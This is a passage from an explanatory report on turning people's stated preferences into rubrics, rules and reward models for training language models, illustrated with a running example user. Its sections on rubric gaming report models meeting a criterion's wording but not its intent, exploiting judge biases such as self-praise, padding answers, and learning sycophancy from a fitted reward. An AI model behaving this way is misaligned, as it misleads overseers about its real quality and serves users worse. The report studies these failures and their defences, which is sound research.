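*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a formula that gives credit for avoiding unwanted qualities. With the same weights, the response above would get 16/31, or about 0.52, and an empty response would get 5/31 instead of 0. Both formulas always rank responses to one prompt in the same order, so the choice matters mainly when someone averages scores over many prompts.

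The fourth root is a compromise between summing an item's ratings and averaging them. Sixteen raters count only twice as much as one, so a single person's +10 outweighs a mean of +4 from sixteen people. This matters because participants never saw one another's written-in items, so only the person who wrote each item rated it, and people seldom invent a criterion that they don't care about. As with averaged ratings of responses, the mean also hides disagreement. An item whose raters split evenly between +10 and −10 contributes nothing.

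### What CoVal leaves out

The cleaning step removed an instruction to "be neutral and take a position on one side" as self-contradictory. It is if taken literally, but the participant may have meant that the model should describe both sides fairly and then reach a conclusion, which is a reasonable request. An interviewer could have asked what they meant, but a classifier applied to a finished form could only keep or drop the item.

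Conditions disappear at the next step, from CoVal-full to CoVal-core. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, CoVal-full includes a preference that the response stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way. CoVal-core calls for thorough pros and cons and leaves the decision to the user, with no exception for strong evidence. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one item in CoVal-full rules out moral or religious commentary "unless asked", and another calls for relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core contains neither, but it does include an item on how polygyny affects gender equality, which the participant behind the first item might well have considered moral commentary.

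The full version keeps the conflicts but can't resolve them, so often no response could satisfy every item, and trying to satisfy them all would make a response very long. Longer rubrics also tend to produce lower scores because there is more to satisfy, so a low score may reflect the number of items rather than the quality of the response.

Even so, rubrics are easier to audit than comparison pairs. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay, the chat version of GPT-5 lost points relative to the reasoning version for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and for not including a short script. A reader who thinks the first criterion doesn't belong can delete it and recompute the scores, which isn't possible with a preference label.

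### Do the scores predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested CoVal on new responses to 140 of the prompts. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries, 982 people in all. Each person ranked three responses per prompt. The first was the crowd's earlier favourite. A language model had revised the second to include up to three items from the rubric. It had revised the third the same number of times for general helpfulness and clarity, without seeing the rubric.

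When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, with a concordance (the share of pairs that the scores put in the same order as the crowd) of 0.75 for CoVal-full and 0.76 for CoVal-core. Chance would give 0.5 on both measures. The scores may predict the average better because many individual differences cancel out in it. They therefore give a developer a fairly good guide to what the crowd prefers, but a weak guide to what a particular member prefers.

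The test also favoured the rubrics in one respect, because the researchers had built one of the three responses to satisfy more rubric items. On the four original responses, concordance was only 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core, even though the people who ranked those responses had also written and rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues say the two sets of figures are hard to compare because the responses differed in kind. Still, the lower figures may better show how the scores rank responses that nobody has revised to fit the rubric.

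The full and core versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so four items captured most of the information in fifteen. But the test compares both versions with the crowd's average, so a short rubric that ignored a minority would score only slightly worse.

### A rubric for Ana

Rubrics have a clear advantage for Ana's condition because each one is written for a particular prompt. The writer can read the draft first and reward bluntness for an argument or gentleness for a personal piece. It is harder to write a rubric for a draft that is both. For example, Ana might submit an essay about her grandmother's life in Berlin that also argues about why the Wall fell, gives the wrong year and contains one clumsy sentence.

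| Criterion | Weight | Source in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the wrong year | 7 | Errors matter "far more" than clumsy sentences |
| Says plainly where the argument is weak | 4 | "Be blunt about my arguments" |
| Is gentle about the passages on her grandmother | 4 | "Go gently when the piece is personal" |
| Points out the clumsy sentence | 1 | Clumsy sentences matter less |
| Rewrites the clumsy sentence | none | She isn't sure |

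All four numbers are guesses. The ratio of 7 to 1 is at least based on something Ana said, but the two 4s are not, because she never compared bluntness with gentleness.

One comment corrects the year, attacks the weak argument, flags the clumsy sentence and is harsh about the grandmother. It scores 12/16, or 0.75. Another corrects the year and is gentle about the grandmother, but only hints at the weak argument and misses the clumsy sentence. It scores 11/16, or 0.69. Training would favour the first comment, although Ana said that harshness makes her stop writing. If she stops, the corrections are no use to her. The value of the other criteria depends on whether the comment is gentle. A weighted sum can't represent that, because each criterion adds the same amount whether or not the comment meets the others.

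The developer could give the gentle criterion more weight. But to ensure that a harsh comment never outscores a gentle one, the criterion's weight would have to exceed 12, the total of the rest, and then a kind comment that corrected nothing would outscore a harsh one that corrected everything. The developer could instead multiply a comment's usual score by zero if it is harsh about the grandmother and by one otherwise. That is closer to what Ana said, but it rules out every harsh comment, and she might accept one sharp phrase in exchange for a good correction.

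Joining Ana's two wishes in one criterion, such as "blunt about the argument and gentle about the grandmother", keeps the connection that splitting them loses, but it makes a model judge less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge had credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 32.9% of them, the criterion had more than one required part and the judge had accepted a response that was missing one.

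The table also leaves out her doubt about rewriting, because giving a criterion no weight records doubt as indifference, just as equal ratings did. It omits her reason for wanting gentleness too, because a judge can't tick off a reason.

### When priorities change during a conversation

Even a well-made rubric can stop fitting a person's needs within one conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* that a distressed person may first need reassurance, then understanding, then advice. Their system, CARE, writes a new rubric at every turn. It divides a total weight of 1 among understanding the person, acknowledging their feelings and helping them act, and writes new criteria for each.

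The researchers trained the rubric writer on 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 comparison pairs labelled by people, and rewarded rubrics that scored the preferred response higher. Models trained with CARE beat earlier methods on three tests of empathetic conversation, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the judge. On a test called EMPA, the best earlier method scored 28.1 and the best CARE model scored 83.5 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, compared with 25.4 and 38.4 when GPT-5.5 was the judge.

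This is a promising way to keep conditions that a fixed rubric loses. But CARE infers what people usually want at a given point in a conversation. If it raised the weight on gentleness because Ana sounded tired, it might be right, but the change would be based on other people's choices, not on anything she had said.

### Rubrics inferred from choices

CoVal's participants stated their criteria directly. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) infers criteria from comparison pairs. A language model reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and writes criteria that would explain the preference. Some are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and others are broader principles, such as using original expressions. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model's choice doesn't match the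 original label. They use the remaining rubrics to train two models, one that writes a rubric from a prompt alone and one that compares responses using that rubric.

Together, the two models averaged 70.1 on a group of tests for reward models, against 61.7 for the best rival of similar size. Without this training, the base model scored 57.7 when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them. Training a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the pair's labels raised its WildBench score from 48.7 to 53.6 and its HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8. DRIFT, which used complaints from real users, had raised the same model's WildBench score to 51.7.

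The check is the weak point when a rubric is meant to capture an individual's wishes, because a rubric can match the person's choice and still get the reason wrong. The comment that Ana preferred on her grandmother essay was gentler than the other but also differed in other ways, so a model might infer "softens its criticism", "opens with praise" or "refers to a specific scene". A judge using any of these would pick the comment she chose, so all three would pass. Reading Ana's transcript would show which one is right, since gentleness is the only one of the three that she asked for.

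Some of the labels behind *OpenRubrics* also come from AI models. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback data, and existing reward models picked the best and worst responses for the medical prompts and some of the science prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from these models and datasets, particularly on subjective or culturally sensitive matters. Because the finished rubric writer receives only the prompt, it can't tailor a rubric to the person who sent the prompt.

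It isn't obvious that rubrics written by people train better models. On the 1,000 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

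The last two are close enough to count as equal. A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and using the answer to write the rubric added 12. So a language model can write useful medical rubrics if it starts from a good answer. Ana's feedback has no reference answer, so the model would have to write the rubric from the transcript.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small models write rubrics for pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more attractive style. They had GPT-5 grade the rubrics, and measured how often a judge trained from the same small model picked the better response.

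| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The gains from good rubrics partly reflect how the rubrics were graded, because GPT-5's criteria included how well each one separated the preferred response from the rejected one. The harm from bad rubrics is more worrying, because it means a judge will follow a misleading rubric to an answer it would otherwise have avoided. Kawabata and Sugawara then trained judges to first decide whether a rubric was helpful and ignore it if not. This raised average accuracy over four tests from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3.

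### How trained models game a rubric

Training with a rubric rewards a model for any response that is marked as meeting the criteria, however it does so. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Shan and Shao describe responses that meet the wording of a criterion but not its intent, for example by announcing "I have ensured safety". They consider it well established that models over-optimise imperfect rewards, but say their account of how models exploit rubric wording is a synthesis of the literature that needs more testing.

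Mahmoud and colleagues did some of that testing. They trained a small model on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, they had a panel of three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and measured the share that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent new progress was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

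The difference also appeared in the quality of the medical answers. The model trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, though it still finished above its starting score. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, which is a further reason to treat their HealthBench gains with caution.

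Common errors were missing one part of a criterion with several parts, giving credit for a claim that the response only implied, and accepting something on the right topic that wasn't the required point. In Ana's case, a judge might decide that a comment meets "corrects the wrong year" when it only advised her to check her dates. GPT-OSS-120B made about one-seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge reduces these errors without eliminating any particular kind.

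In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bias to the judge, so they knew exactly what a model could exploit. A response got its normal rubric score plus 0.5 if it had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its total score rose while its normal score stalled or fell. Training on health prompts without a bonus raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1 instead.

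The model learned to exploit a judge's bias sooner when, early in training, responses with the favoured feature also tended to be good. This result comes from only six runs, but it suggests a risk for Ana. Gentle comments often contain compliments, so if a judge slightly favoured compliments, a model trained on her rubric would probably learn to exploit that bias quickly.

Even a perfect judge would not fix gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare a trained model's responses with those of the model it started as. The strong models preferred the trained model when they could see the rubric, but they preferred the original when they couldn't, even when GPT-OSS-120B had been the training judge. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

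The formula helps to explain this, because every weight in their data was positive. An extra claim could raise the score but never lower it, so the safest policy was to say more. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on CoVal scores could cause the same problem. For Ana's draft, such a rubric would favour a comment that listed thirty possible faults, as long as one of them was the wrong year. Negative criteria for padding and false claims should help, but only with faults that someone has foreseen.

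Researchers have begun to work on defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), as *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises it, leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to tailor responses to one checklist, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacked. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise criteria and their weights during training, while trying to preserve what the original rubric required. If the original came from a transcript, a developer could show the person each revised criterion and ask whether they still agree. For a rubric as short as Ana's, that would take a minute or two.

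## How does a conversation become written rules?

A rubric applies to one prompt, so its writer can read Ana's draft first. A rule has to work for drafts nobody has seen yet, so its writer has to generalise, for instance by deciding that what Ana said about personal pieces also applies to a travel diary.

A developer or a language model picks out the statements of preference in a transcript, rewrites each one as a rule that covers a class of cases, merges duplicates, and decides what to do when two rules conflict. The rules then need some way to affect behaviour. A judge can apply them to each response, a classifier can detect violations, or a model can generate comparison pairs from them.

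### Rules for one person

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) automates these steps for a single person. Its system, CLIPR, helps a robot or assistant choose between several acceptable actions. If someone asks for a drink with their sandwich, iced green tea, water and coffee all meet the request, and the right choice depends on the person's tastes.

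CLIPR starts with about ten example requests, each with a list of possible actions but no record of what the person would choose. A language model looks for ways the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and checks which of these the conversation hasn't covered. It asks the person about one of them, adds the answer to the transcript and repeats the process. It stops when it judges that it could write down all the person's preferences, or after ten questions. The model then writes a numbered list of rules, using the transcript and the examples.

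The examples keep the questions relevant but also limit what they cover. If no example involves guests, CLIPR is unlikely to ask what the person serves to guests. The stopping rule depends on the model detecting what information it lacks, and the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested did this badly.

A published excerpt from one session shows how the wording can change between a person's answer and the rule. CLIPR asked about drinks with a meal, and the person answered "Cold, always." The rule became "Always serve drinks cold", which also covers a drink at bedtime. That may be what the person meant, but the question was only about meals. The person also said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the rule bans it after lunch. If the person finished lunch at 12:30, an agent following the rule would withhold coffee at 1 pm, even though their limit was 2 pm.

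People may not notice such changes when they read the rules. In a study with 30 participants, 96.7% agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences. Agreeing with a list of sensible rules is easier than thinking of cases where they go wrong.

CLIPR can correct some mistakes later. It assumes that the person accepts or corrects each decision, and it tracks the accuracy of successive batches. It considers asking a further question when

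average accuracy so far − accuracy of the latest batch > α · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the batch accuracies and α is usually 1.5. If accuracy has averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, a batch below 68% sets off a review. CLIPR adopts a revised set of rules only if it does at least as well on decisions the person has already judged. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of the 33 revisions that CLIPR proposed.

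Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with eight alternatives on three sets of household tasks. The table shows how often the decisions of CLIPR and five of the alternatives matched the user's preference, averaged over four language models.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE (raw transcript) | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
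| CIPHER (infers preferences from corrections) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| TidyBot (rules from labelled examples) | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Labelled examples, no rules | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

They take CLIPR's lead over GATE as a sign that compiling a conversation into rules is worthwhile. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, though, because CLIPR also used the examples to help choose its questions and could ask for more information when its accuracy fell. The users were also simulated by Claude Opus 4.6, which worked from fixed profiles and was told never to invent a preference outside them, whereas real people may well make up an answer on the spot.

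In the study with real participants, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of kitchen scenarios similar to its examples, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In less familiar scenarios, where a rule has to generalise, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, and Hyk and Saisubramanian claim no significant advantage for CLIPR.

A practical advantage of rules is that one model can use those learned by another. Models often did about as well with another model's rules as with their own, and sometimes better. CLIPR's agent reads the rules each time it makes a decision, but CLIPR doesn't train a model on them. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences, and uncertainty about preferences, to future work, so Ana would be a difficult user for CLIPR.

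### Choosing and merging statements from a crowd

When many people contribute, more of the work goes into selecting and merging what they say. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which 1,002 US adults helped to write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis rather than being interviewed. On this website, people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that they thought a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275.

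The researchers then needed a way to choose among the statements. Polis sorted voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

Suppose 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, which is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the statement fails. It would fail even if the first group were twice as large, which would mean 83% of all voters agreed. Since agreement within a group can't exceed 100%, every statement that passed had the support of at least 72.3% of each group, by the researchers' estimate.

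*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only the groups Polis identified. If 14% of each group objected to a statement, perhaps because it affected them in particular, the score would be 0.74 and the statement would pass.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. This kept the two constitutions comparable for training.

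Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. Most of their decisions look harmless, such as combining "AI should be easily understandable" with a request for clear and concise answers. Others changed the meaning more, such as treating "The AI should be fair" as already covered by "The AI must be fair and impartial". Someone who thinks fairness sometimes means giving extra help to people who are worse off might have agreed with the first statement but not the second.

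Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction to a model judge, beginning "Choose the response that". One participant had written "Never sexually harass". The moderators expanded this to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and in the constitution it became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". These edits turned an absolute ban into a comparison of two responses based on how users would perceive them. Each edit is defensible, since the judge needs something to compare, but the participant never voted on the final wording.

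### Settling conflicts between values

The public constitution has no procedure for resolving conflicts between its principles. Huang and colleagues say that they left trade-offs to the model and gave every principle equal weight, although some probably mattered more to people than others. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, add that many of the statements are too vague to guide a model, such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Two people who agree with such a statement may interpret it differently, as with "truthful" in the PRISM survey.

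Moral Graph Elicitation starts with a chat. The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone who wanted a description of the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what a chatbot should consider when answering.

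The interviewer looks for what a participant pays attention to when making a choice, and keeps only what they care about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for meeting an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. The interviewer would keep only the quietness, because it reflects something the person values, while being open is a practical requirement. GPT-4 writes what remains on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant can edit the card.

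Klingefjord and colleagues show that a broad word like "honesty" can become at least three more specific cards. One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another is about phrasing things so that the listener won't misunderstand, and a third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. A judge comparing two responses could choose differently depending on which card it had.

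To settle conflicts, the researchers asked participants which of two values was wiser in a particular context. A new value counted as wiser if it clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else that mattered. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

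Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more when it comes from a value that others already point to. If people consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D also benefits from the support for A. A simple vote count would ignore this indirect support. On the abortion question, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. It was the value most often expressed by women who had considered or had an abortion. The researchers present this as a sign that the graph can give weight to relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand. It is a single case, and there were only 60 such conversations.

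Participants liked the process. Most (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph had given their own value a fair position, even when others had judged a different value wiser. The method scored higher on these questions than two Polis votes the researchers ran with similar samples.

Two parts of the method make the consensus harder to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values seem a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed may have been responding to a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge that the model's bias could have this effect. A good test would be to show some people a story in which the values change in the opposite direction. The interviewer also steers people away from rules and slogans towards the values behind them. A participant who began with "Abortion is murder" still ended up with a values card.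 But some people who state a rule want exactly that rule, and a card about supporting a person in distress may no longer express it.

The graph preserves conditions better than a list of principles does, because every arrow belongs to a context. For Ana, gentleness could rank above bluntness for personal writing and below it for arguments. The researchers dropped conflicts they could not resolve, about 4% of the total, and left those decisions to the model. They didn't train a model on the graph, so the study provides evidence about how people felt about the process and the graph, not about how a chatbot trained on it would behave.

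### Changing rules that already exist

By contrast, OpenAI already had its Model Spec in August 2025 and wanted to find where the public disagreed with it. The people behind the CoVal rubrics ranked responses and explained their choices without reading the Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company turned those judgements into proposed changes to the Spec.

First, a reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on how the model read the Spec. OpenAI gives the example of the Spec's statement that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to quite different rankings depending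 on how it is read.

OpenAI then tried two ways of writing proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, suggested new wording, ranked the responses again under that wording and kept the suggestions that increased agreement with the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the participants' judgements and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported, contradicted or didn't address each one. In one conversation the researcher inferred that people would want the system to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The second version wouldn't work for a million people, though, because a researcher couldn't read all their reasons.

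OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It separated changes of principle from clarifications, where the Spec already implied what people wanted but was ambiguously worded. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. Reviewers also considered issues that participants had no reason to think about while ranking four responses, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. OpenAI noted, for example, that people had judged erotica without considering children's safety. Based on this review, it adopted only some of the proposals.

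The reviewers had good reasons to look beyond the rankings, but this made the final rules depend heavily on how they interpreted participants' explanations. OpenAI did not check the finished proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

### From rules to a reward

Once the rules are final, developers must choose how to apply them in training. Wang and Xiong describe an early approach used for Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in 2022. Researchers wrote rules for its behaviour, asked people to mark responses that broke them, and used those labels to train a classifier, called a rule reward model, to detect violations. They then trained Sparrow using both this classifier and an ordinary reward model based on preferences, and it broke the rules less often. The people who labelled violations had to decide what each rule meant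 in practice, so the classifier learned their interpretation.

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer generates two responses to a prompt, and a model chooses between them according to a principle from the constitution. The model's choices become the comparison labels.

This is awkward when principles conflict. One principle in the public constitution favours clear and concise answers, and another favours information reflecting all sides. Suppose a short answer gives one side of a dispute and a long one gives both. The judge would pick the short answer under the first principle and the long one under the second. If both principles come up equally often, the labels split 50/50 and the fitted Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers is zero. Another principle in the constitution is to choose the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". With equal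 weights, that principle influences the labels as much as one about not encouraging self-harm.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The constitutions overlapped by roughly half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks information. The two models did about equally well at general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

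When people compared the models in conversation, the models did not differ significantly in helpfulness, and they differed by a barely significant 22 Elo points on harm. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model rated 22 points higher wins about 53 comparisons in 100. The paper calls this measure harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it is unclear which model the difference favours.

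Some answers differed in the expected direction. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a trained model follows a specific principle. It also cited work in which a few very general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but specific ones helped with finer details of behaviour, which are what most of Ana's preferences concern.

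Gaebler, Isley and colleagues took a more detailed approach in *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026). They used Claude Opus 4.7 to convert Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria that a judge can score separately. They wanted each criterion to cover one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it, so they made excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separate criteria. This would suit Ana, because one comment can be too harsh about her grandmother and too soft about her argument.

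In their experiments, Gaebler and colleagues used the 89 criteria whose scores varied enough between responses or that they planned to adjust. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's scores, as in a rubric. The constitution covers priorities at length but doesn't include 89 weights, so they had three open models rank responses with the constitution as guidance, and fitted weights to each model's rankings.

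For one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged agreeing with users to please them, although the constitution explicitly discourages this. Gemma tended to rank sycophantic responses higher even though it had the rule available. The problem would have been hard to find in a conventional reward model, but here the researchers could see the weight and change it to a penalty. They tested the change by asking for ratings of the same text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty made the gap between the two ratings much smaller. The gap also shrank for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions.

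Adjusting the weights also shows how much a written rule can leave open. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, all three models became more helpful and also more harmful. A constitution can include a rule that responses should be helpful and avoid harm, but that rule, like Ana's "far more", allows many different balances, and somebody has to choose one.

Their method doesn't settle whether a model would learn to game the criteria, because they trained the models to imitate the highest-scoring responses from a fixed collection. Unlike the models in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, these models couldn't search for new responses that would fool the judge.

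### Rules inferred from existing labels

A developer who has comparison pairs but no transcript can infer rules from the pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference labels into a short list of principles. AUTORULE (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts rules from labels and then uses them in training.

In one method, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read 256 pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, each labelled with the preferred response, and explained why that response was better. The model then extracted rules from each explanation and merged similar ones, which typically cut the list to 1 or 2% of its original length. During training, a small Llama model checked each response against every rule. The share of rules that the response satisfied was rescaled and added to the score from an ordinary reward model to give the final reward.

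The trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. The best model without the rules won 16.8%. Some of the gain may come from an additional instruction to the judge to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was concise. This instruction is less likely to explain the whole difference because two of the comparison models had their own measures against long answers.

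The obvious way to test inferred rules is to check whether a judge using them can reproduce the original labels. Wang and Xiong checked their rules against 1,024 new UltraFeedback pairs and describe the agreement as good. It was higher for rules extracted from MT-Bench, which was labeled by people, than for rules from UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4. But they calculated each rule's agreement only on pairs where one response satisfied the rule and the other didn't. A rule that separates the responses in 10 pairs out of 100 and matches the label in 8 of them would have 80% agreement, even though it doesn't help with the other 90 pairs. High agreement for individual rules therefore doesn't mean that the whole list can replace the labels.

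The judge's own inconsistency also limits how well any rules can reproduce labels. When Wang and Xiong repeated each check 100 times with randomness in the output, the judge gave its more common answer about 83% of the time on average. (Random guessing would score a little over 50%.)

As with rubrics inferred from choices, even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rules match people's reasons. A wrong reason can do more damage in a rule because the rule applies to every prompt.

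### Two rules for Ana

Here are two rules that a developer might write from Ana's transcript.

> 1. When a draft makes an argument, say plainly where the argument is weak. When a draft is personal, word criticism gently.
> 2. Correct factual errors before commenting on clumsy sentences.

The first rule keeps Ana's condition, which a merging step could easily have removed by combining the two sentences into "Be honest and kind". But the rule doesn't define "gently". Ana might want softer wording, some praise or just fewer criticisms at once, and a judge would have to pick one of these meanings. Attaching an example of a comment she found gentle would help.

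The second rule turns the strength of Ana's preference into an ordering. A judge could take "before" to mean that any factual correction outweighs any improvement in style, which is stronger than what she said, or only that the correction should appear first in the comment. A comment that fixed one date and then listed 40 clumsy sentences would satisfy the second reading, but Ana might find it exhausting.

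The developer could turn her doubt about rewriting into a third rule, that the system should ask first, but would then be choosing that rule for her.

Now suppose Ana writes about her months in hospital to argue that hospitals should let relatives stay overnight. The weakest point in her argument is that one person's experience can't show what would be best for most patients. Under the first half of rule 1, the system should state this flaw plainly. But doing so also criticizes how she has used a painful part of her life, so under the second half it should be gentle. The system can't be blunt in some paragraphs and gentle in others, as it could with the essay about her grandmother, because here the personal story is the evidence for the argument.

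A judge comparing a blunt comment with a gentle one could justify either choice under rule 1. The transcript doesn't show whether gentleness or bluntness should take priority when a draft is both personal and argumentative, so it would be better to show Ana the two comments, ask which she would rather receive, and write the exception from her answer.

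## What does a reward model learn when the conditions are left out?

Ana wants blunt comments on her arguments and gentle ones on her personal pieces. Suppose a developer shows her 100 pairs of comments, each with a blunt version and a gentle version, and she always picks the style she asked for. Of these pairs, 70 concern arguments and 30 concern personal pieces, but the developer keeps only the two comments and her choice. As far as the reward model can tell, she simply picks blunt comments 70 times in 100. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is

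ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

in favour of bluntness. It applies to every draft, including the essay about her grandmother. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split, training would multiply the odds of a blunt comment by about 4,800.

Now suppose that a blunt comment is worth 1 more to her than a gentle one when she is writing an argument, and 5 less when the piece is personal, because she may stop writing. The average value of bluntness is

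0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

so the reward model prefers the style that serves her worse. The 5 is invented, but any cost above about 2.3 makes the average negative. The labels favour bluntness as soon as arguments make up more than half of her comparisons. With these values, she is better off with bluntness everywhere only if they make up more than five-sixths.

Being gentle everywhere would score 0 on the same scale, and following her condition would score 0.7. So getting the average right would recover only part of what she loses, and she would still get gentle comments on her arguments.

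The example somewhat overstates the Bradley–Terry model's error, because it assumes that Ana never wavers. If she chose as the formula predicts, she would pick the blunt comment for 73% of arguments and under 1% of personal pieces, or 51.4% overall. The fitted gap would shrink to about 0.055 but still have the wrong sign. It would shrink because her wavering over arguments shows that she cares less about them, so the fit reflects some of the strength of her preferences.

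### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It could be the kind of draft, who is choosing, the instructions they were following or a momentary lapse of judgement.

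If u(a, z) is the value of response a in hidden context z, the labels show only how often a beats b across all the contexts:

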